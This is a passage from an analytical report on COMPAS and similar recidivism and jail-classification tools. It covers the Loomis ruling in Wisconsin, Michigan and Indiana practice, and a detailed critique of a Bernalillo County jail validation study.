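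The court held that a judge can consider a group-based score alongside other information about the defendant and still treat the defendant as an individual. The argument against this would have been stronger if the score had decided the sentence.

The court said that considering sex was "necessary to achieve statistical accuracy", as quoted in a news report in the AI Incident Database. The evidence supports this, since the labels in Broward County were not calibrated separately for women and overstated their risk. But Loomis had not claimed a violation of equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified differences in treatment. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues found in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) that American policies on these tools contradict each other on whether to use some demographic features, so *Loomis* doesn't settle the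 matter.

### What judges may do with the score

The court ruled that judges may not use COMPAS risk scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. They may use a score to divert a low-risk person from prison, to set conditions of probation, or to judge whether someone can be supervised safely in the community.

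The last of these uses is hard to separate from the forbidden ones, because a judge who decides that someone can't be supervised safely will usually choose prison over probation. The requirement for independent reasons helps only a little, because the obvious reasons, such as a long record, are also inputs to the score. A judge who cites both may be counting the same convictions twice.

In an earlier Wisconsin case, Paul Zilly was convicted of stealing a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecution and defence agreed on a year in county jail. Murphy recounts, from ProPublica's reporting, that Judge James Babler saw Zilly's high score for violence, rejected the deal and imposed two years in prison. On appeal, Tim Brennan, who had created COMPAS, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. Babler then cut the prison term to 18 months and said that he would probably have given that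 sentence without COMPAS.

*Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* (Loudermilk Bhatia, 2024), a University of Chicago undergraduate thesis, looked for such effects in the department's data. Sentences did not get longer as risk levels rose, and low-risk people spent more time in prison on average. Loudermilk Bhatia concludes that judges depart from the COMPAS risk level. But COMPAS mostly ignores the current offence, so someone with no record who commits a very serious crime can score low and still get a long sentence. Measuring the score's influence would require comparing the sentences of people with similar crimes and records but different scores, or the sentences given by judges who saw the scores with those given by judges who didn't.

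### The cautions and the missing validation

The court also required every presentence report with a COMPAS risk assessment to carry written cautions, some of which are now out of date.

| Caution required in 2016 | Position since |
|---|---|
| Northpointe has used trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors | Staff can add up the COMPAS-R score by hand |
| Scores identify high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk individual | Still true of any statistical forecast |
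| Some studies question whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minorities as high risk | No published test on Wisconsin's population |
| COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and no cross-validation on a Wisconsin population has been completed | Wisconsin norms since January 2016, but no published validation |
| Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions, not for sentencing | The department still puts scores in its case management software, where staff write presentence reports |

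The warning about the national sample was already partly wrong when the court issued it. *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), a notice from the corrections department, says that new assessments would use Wisconsin norm groups from 25 January 2016. The Core group had 76,776 assessments, and the group for Reentry and a form called Legacy had 16,967.

The notice says the larger, more recent sample would increase validity, but this confuses norming with validation. New norms move the boundaries between risk labels without changing the order of the raw scores, and they use no data on who reoffended.

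New norms can also change a person's decile score when their answers haven't changed. Wisconsin's scores had mostly been lower than the national group's, so a probationer who gave identical answers in 2015 and 2016 could have moved up a decile. The department expected only slight shifts, but even a slight shift can change the risk label of someone near a cutoff.

Jackson told legislators in August 2016 that a validation study was under way, with results expected that autumn. In March 2017 the department was still trying to get arrest data, and it planned to test whether COMPAS predicted accurately across the whole population. The 2023 and 2025 annual reports describe COMPAS at length without mentioning a Wisconsin validation, and Loudermilk Bhatia was still calling for rigorous external studies in 2024. The thesis found that higher-risk people returned to prison more often, which is encouraging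 but is not a formal validation. Nobody appears to have published a completed Wisconsin validation. Even if the department finished its study of the old Core, it would need another for COMPAS-R.

Without local results, officials relied on figures from elsewhere. Hoy told the 2017 meeting that COMPAS is "correct about 70-73% of the time". These figures look like AUCs, not shares of correct forecasts. In Broward County, COMPAS had an AUC of about 0.70 in some analyses, but its medium-or-high flag correctly classified 65% of people. Hoy also said that adding professional judgement brings accuracy to about 80%. Testing that claim would require recording how staff changed each score and following up the people whose scores they changed.

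The court said that the cautions should be updated as evidence accumulates, and that the department could remove the fourth caution or explain the results once a Wisconsin study was completed. The ruling does not require the department to carry out the study, so the department can keep printing the warning.

### Michigan: needs instead of risk

Michigan also puts COMPAS results in presentence reports, but for a narrower purpose. According to the Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017), staff have completed COMPAS for every presentence report since February 2014, mainly because the COMPAS and presentence interviews covered much of the same material. The results are meant to shape the supervision plan, not a recommendation for prison or probation. In the new report format, a grid lists each need, its score and a matching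 recommendation, such as a condition of probation.

Michigan uses four versions of COMPAS: Core at sentencing and in the community, Reentry before parole, extra scales for women, and a youth form for males under 17. The adult risk scales predict arrest within three years for a violent felony and for a non-violent felony. A "high" score therefore means something different in Michigan than in Wisconsin, where the general scale covers any new crime.

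The department tried the format in two of Kalamazoo County's four circuit courts from August 2015. After almost 350 reports, both judges wrote that the needs information had not changed their sentences but had helped them match probation terms to the person. Judges may not notice when such information influences them, and Babler estimated its influence on him only after an appeal. The county's other two courts could have served as a comparison, but the manual does not report one.

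The manual's evidence on accuracy comes largely from Northpointe. It includes a study that followed 17,913 people on their first release and counted new felony convictions, although the scales forecast arrests. The sample in Northpointe's separate study of 21,101 Michigan probationers is closer to the people whom judges place on probation.

For needs scores, it matters more whether each scale measures one consistent problem. The manual reports each scale's Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as the items on the scale agree more closely, based on data from 47,679 people. It gives 0.7 as the usual minimum, but seven of the 18 scales fall below that. Vocation/education has an alpha of 0.69 and social adjustment 0.56, so a judge should be more cautious about basing a probation condition on the social adjustment score than on the vocation/education score.

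### Indiana and the LSI-R

The Indiana Supreme Court had set a similar limit on the LSI-R six years before *Loomis*. In *Malenchik v. State* (2010), the defendant objected to the trial judge considering his scores on the LSI-R and the SASSI, a screening questionnaire for substance abuse. He argued that the tools were unreliable, unfairly discriminatory and irrelevant to the aggravating circumstances listed in Indiana law.

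The court upheld the sentence. It ruled that the scores are neither aggravating nor mitigating circumstances, so a judge can't lengthen a sentence because of a high score or shorten it because of a low one. But it encouraged judges to use these tools as "supplemental considerations in crafting a penal program", for example when choosing treatment or conditions of probation. The LSI-R's own manual also states that the instrument is not designed to help establish a just penalty.

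Secrecy was less of a problem in Indiana because a defence lawyer can check an LSI-R total by hand. COMPAS-R may now allow the same check in Wisconsin, if defendants get the completed form and the scoring rules.

### Rulings and laws since 2016

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, and no later ruling appears to have displaced the Wisconsin decision. In *State v. Guise* (2018), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a sentence for which the judge had considered a different tool, the Iowa Risk Revised.

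Courts have made slower progress on secrecy. In *Flores v. Stanford*, a federal case in New York, the plaintiffs' expert was Cynthia Rudin, who had helped reconstruct how COMPAS treats age. Nguyen and colleagues report that the owners of COMPAS imposed strict confidentiality terms on her in 2021. An expert under such terms can help one group of plaintiffs, but defendants in other cases can't use what she learns.

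A 2024 Nebraska law required the state's prison department to study the risk tools that prisons, the parole board and the probation service use. *Risk Assessment Study* (Welch, 2025) was the result. California has a stricter rule, section 1320.35 of its Penal Code, which requires pretrial agencies that use a risk tool to validate it at least every three years and publish information about how it works. The rule covers only the pretrial stage, so it doesn't apply to the COMPAS scores that California's prisons use.

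## Bernalillo County, New Mexico: a vendor's jail validation repeated by a university

Jails also use a Northpointe instrument to predict who will break the rules in custody, rather than who will reoffend after release. The Metropolitan Detention Center in Bernalillo County, which includes Albuquerque, uses COMPAS to decide where to house people and how closely officers watch them. The vendor validated the instrument there in 2020. In January 2026, Alex Severson of the University of New Mexico repeated the validation on newer cases and found an AUC of 0.585, well below what COMPAS usually achieves when predicting new arrests.

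### Sorting people within 72 hours

Severson's study, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, describes two stages of classification. At booking, staff choose a temporary cell and check for emergencies without using COMPAS. People who remain in custody then go through primary classification, in which trained staff use COMPAS to put each person in one of nine custody levels, grouped into minimum, medium and maximum security. The jail's policy requires this within 72 hours of admission, and staff usually finish within a day. People who leave before this stage never get a score.

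A federal court supervises the jail because detainees sued in 1995 over crowding and other conditions. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Granting Approval of Settlement Agreement* (2016) sets out the current settlement, which requires a court-appointed expert to check, among other things, that the jail has an "objective classification system" that protects people from an unreasonable risk of harm. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *McClendon v. City of Albuquerque* lists the case as still open. Severson wrote the study for the jail, partly to inform the court's monitor, so the jail had a reason to hope for a good result.

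"Objective" here means that staff apply fixed criteria instead of relying on their impressions, so an objective system can still predict badly. Austin (1998), in *Objective Jail Classification Systems*, a guide for the federal National Institute of Corrections, treats validity as a separate test, which requires the custody level to reflect a person's true risk of disruptive and violent behaviour in the facility. He also warns that jail staff often have to rely on interview answers they can't verify before the person leaves.

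### Which product sets the custody level

Severson describes the instrument as COMPAS Core, but the study analyses only security levels, which Core does not usually produce. The "Decision Tree" for jails that equivant listed in 2017 is a separate product, COMPAS Classification, which the company described as "validated, court tested and reliable". According to equivant's *Classification Module* page, it helps jails manage misconduct and housing.

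The jail probably uses the Decision Tree. *An Examination of the COMPAS Classification*, equivant's summary of a similar jail study for the sheriff of Franklin County, uses both "Northpointe Classification" and "COMPAS Classification" as names for the tool, and a jail or researcher could easily shorten either one to COMPAS. The workload also suggests the Decision Tree, because Bernalillo's staff recorded about 50 classifications a day and the full COMPAS questionnaire takes about an hour. This evidence isn't conclusive, but the jail's contract or classification manual would show which product it uses.

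Austin describes two common designs for jail classification. An additive system gives points for factors such as the current charge, past convictions, escapes and earlier discipline in custody. On the sample form in his guide, five points or fewer usually means minimum custody, six to ten means medium and 11 or more means maximum. A decision tree is a sequence of questions and needs no arithmetic. Austin, Sparkman and Allen (2017), in *Evaluation of the Sacramento County Jail Inmate Classification and T-SEP Systems*, explain that Northpointe's decision tree applies only the items needed for each security level. They add that the buyer can't change the instrument and that Northpointe had developed no version for women.

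If Bernalillo uses the tree, the county's results are weak evidence about the recidivism scales that researchers tested in Broward County and California, and the good results for those scales can't support the tree. The study also wouldn't test Core's misconduct scale.

The tree may also have a different purpose from a risk scale. Austin found that both designs rely on legal and policy factors "rather than factors believed to predict in-custody behavior". A jail might reasonably hold a man charged with murder in maximum security because an escape would be disastrous, even if he is unlikely to break any rules. That policy would lower the AUC for misconduct.

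### What the two validations found

Jackson and Mendoza carried out the 2020 validation for the vendor. According to Severson, they compared misconduct across the three security levels, accounted for time in jail, and examined how often staff overrode the instrument. Severson gives none of their results, and the study doesn't appear to be public, so outsiders can't check whether the vendor found higher accuracy than the university did, as the allegiance effect would predict. equivant's summary of the Franklin County study gives the number of bookings (35,923) but also omits accuracy figures.

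The jail had changed since 2020. Its population grew by 30.3% between 2019 and 2024, while jail populations nationally fell by 15.3%, according to *Review of the Metropolitan Detention Center Population* (Guerin and Ferguson, 2025). A larger share of bookings was also for felonies.

Severson followed 40,170 bookings of 18,916 people between April 2021 and December 2024. The main outcome was any recorded infraction during the stay, whether or not the jail later upheld it.

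| | Minimum | Medium | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings | 16,356 | 21,902 | 1,912 |
| Average stay in days | 21.9 | 38.6 | 63.2 |
| Any infraction | 9.9% | 16.6% | 26.6% |
| Major violation | 5.0% | 8.5% | 14.4% |
| Incidents per 1,000 people per 30 days | 235 | 240 | 276 |
| Estimated share with an infraction by day 30 | 20.0% | 21.5% | 26.3% |
| Estimated share with an infraction by day 90 | 32.5% | 39.7% | 49.4% |

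Misconduct rose with each security level, but the levels did a poor job of separating people who committed misconduct from those who didn't. The AUC of 0.585 is "fair" under equivant's 2019 guide, although the company had cited a standard of 0.70 a year earlier. Severson calls the AUC typical for misconduct and cites the 2022 review by Fazel and colleagues, but that review covered tools used at sentencing to predict reoffending.

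As a forecast of misconduct, the maximum-security label was correct for 26.6% of the bookings that received it. Some of the other 73% might have had infractions under looser security, because closer supervision and single cells leave fewer chances to break rules, although officers also notice more. Of the bookings with an infraction, 91% were in medium or minimum security, so the maximum label missed most of them.

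Severson suggests that COMPAS may be more useful for identifying people at low risk, because 90.1% of minimum-security bookings had no infraction. But 85.6% of all bookings had none, so the minimum label improves on a random choice by only 4.5 percentage points.

### Allowing for time in jail

People who stay longer have more time to commit infractions. Only 1.4% of one-day stays involved an infraction, compared with 40.0% of stays longer than 30 days. Maximum-security bookings lasted almost three times as long as minimum-security ones, so part of the rise from 9.9% to 26.6% is due to longer stays.

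Dividing incidents by time in jail makes the gaps much smaller. The maximum group's rate was then 17% higher than the minimum group's, and the medium group's was 2% higher. In discussing the results, Severson cites figures adjusted for exposure as showing that maximum-security bookings had nearly three times the misconduct rate of minimum-security ones, but that ratio matches the unadjusted percentages.

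The 17% figure is probably too low, though, because infractions were more frequent early in a stay. Severson's figures by length of stay imply that people held for a week or less had roughly twice the daily infraction rate of people held for more than a month. Maximum-security bookings include more long stays, which lowers their average daily rate.

Comparing the estimated share of each group with an infraction by a given day is fairer because it accounts for people who leave sooner. By day 30, the maximum group was about 1.3 times as likely as the minimum group to have had an infraction, and by day 90 about 1.5 times. Minimum and medium security, which together cover 95% of bookings, barely differed in the first month. Half of all bookings lasted six days or less, so for most people, being classified as minimum rather than medium security predicted almost nothing about how they would behave.

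Higher-security people stay longer, which also inflates the AUC a little. Group sizes estimated from Severson's margins of error give an AUC of about 0.55 for stays under a week and 0.58 for stays of 90 days or more.

### Three categories, overrides and repeat bookings

Having only three categories, however, lowers the AUC because it creates many ties. ProPublica found a similar drop in Broward County. If scores follow a bell curve, Bernalillo's figures imply an AUC of about 0.61 for a finer scale. Severson attributes the drop to collapsing a continuous COMPAS score, but a decision tree has no such score. The jail's nine custody levels may be the finest measure available, and the study could have tested them.

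Staff overrode 4.8% of COMPAS classifications, for any of 14 approved reasons ranging from threats against staff to developmental disability. Severson planned to leave these cases out because COMPAS had not set the final level. It would have been better to keep them and test the level COMPAS recommended, because leaving them out removes the people for whom staff thought the instrument was most wrong, which may make it look slightly better. The results section lists exclusions only for missing misconduct records and missing release dates, so it isn't clear whether the overridden cases were removed.

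Severson treats the low override rate as evidence that staff use COMPAS objectively and reliably. Austin expects staff to override 5% to 15% of cases on their own judgement, but Bernalillo's rate had fallen to 3.5% by 2024. As with New York's probation officers, staff could be accepting the COMPAS result because they agree with it or out of habit. The override rate also doesn't measure inter-rater reliability, which needs its own test.

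Although 58% of the people in the data had a single booking, the rest account for 73% of all bookings, and one person had 35. Severson counted every booking as a separate observation. Someone who breaks rules on one stay is more likely to do so on the next, so the 40,170 bookings provide less information than bookings of 40,170 different people would. The true margin of error is therefore wider than the reported range of 0.576 to 0.594. Repeating the analysis with one randomly chosen booking per person would show whether frequent detainees affect the result.

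### What the jail records as misconduct

Recorded misconduct in jail depends on officers' discretion even more than arrests do. Disobedience or insubordination was the most common infraction, making up about a quarter of the violations that the jail classes as major. Codes for violence made up 16%. The "major violation" row in the table is therefore a poor guide to how well the levels predict assaults, which matter most when staff choose cellmates. Severson did not test violence separately.

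The infraction count includes charges that the jail dismissed. Of all bookings, 14.4% had an infraction, but only 8.9% had one that the jail upheld. If the same ratio held in maximum security, about 16% of maximum-security labels would have been followed by an upheld infraction, compared with 26.6% followed by any infraction.

The AUC was similar for men (0.588) and women (0.581), but men and women with the same label had different rates of misconduct. In medium security, women had 284 incidents per 1,000 people per 30 days and men had 230. The labels therefore understated women's misconduct relative to men's, whereas in Broward they overstated women's risk of a new arrest. The rate for women in maximum security was even higher, but it is based on 22 bookings.

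Age made a larger difference. In Severson's model, people aged 17 to 24 in minimum security had an expected rate of 442, compared with 327 for people over 39 in maximum security. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the model's rates for all three age groups in maximum security are higher than the overall rate of 276, so the exact values are doubtful. Still, age may well predict misconduct as accurately as security level does, which would be easy to check.

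### A draft with errors

The copy on the university's website is headed "DRAFT: DO NOT CIRCULATE", and no final version appears to be public. Severson gives the number of dismissed charges as 2,155 in the text but 9,236 in a table. The lower number can't be right, because about 3,450 bookings had at least one dismissed charge. Severson also reports a Gini coefficient of −0.453 for how unevenly infractions are spread across people, although the coefficient should lie between 0 and 1.

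The main findings are better supported. Recalculating the AUC from the number of bookings with and without infractions at each level again gives 0.585, and recalculating the rates from the incident totals and average stays gives the same 235, 240 and 276.

### Classifying people again

About 2% of the people booked (389 of 18,916) accounted for 35% of all infractions. Severson suggests directing interventions at the highest-risk people, but these 389 were identified only after the infractions occurred. Maximum-security bookings, the group COMPAS flagged in advance, accounted for about 10% of incidents.

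A person's conduct in custody would probably be a better guide after the first few weeks. Austin recommends reviewing custody levels every 60 to 90 days, based mainly on behaviour since admission, because the first classification may be wrong. According to Austin and colleagues, the early version of Northpointe's jail system had no reclassification component.

Bernalillo has the records to test whether reassessment improves prediction. Staff made 73,992 classifications between 2021 and 2024, and some people were reclassified during a single stay. Researchers could compare how well the first and later levels predict infractions after reclassification. Severson did not examine reclassification, reasoning that COMPAS scores people in the same way each time. The study also doesn't specify which level it used for people classified more than once in a stay. If it used the latest, some infractions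 may have raised the level that then appeared to predict them.
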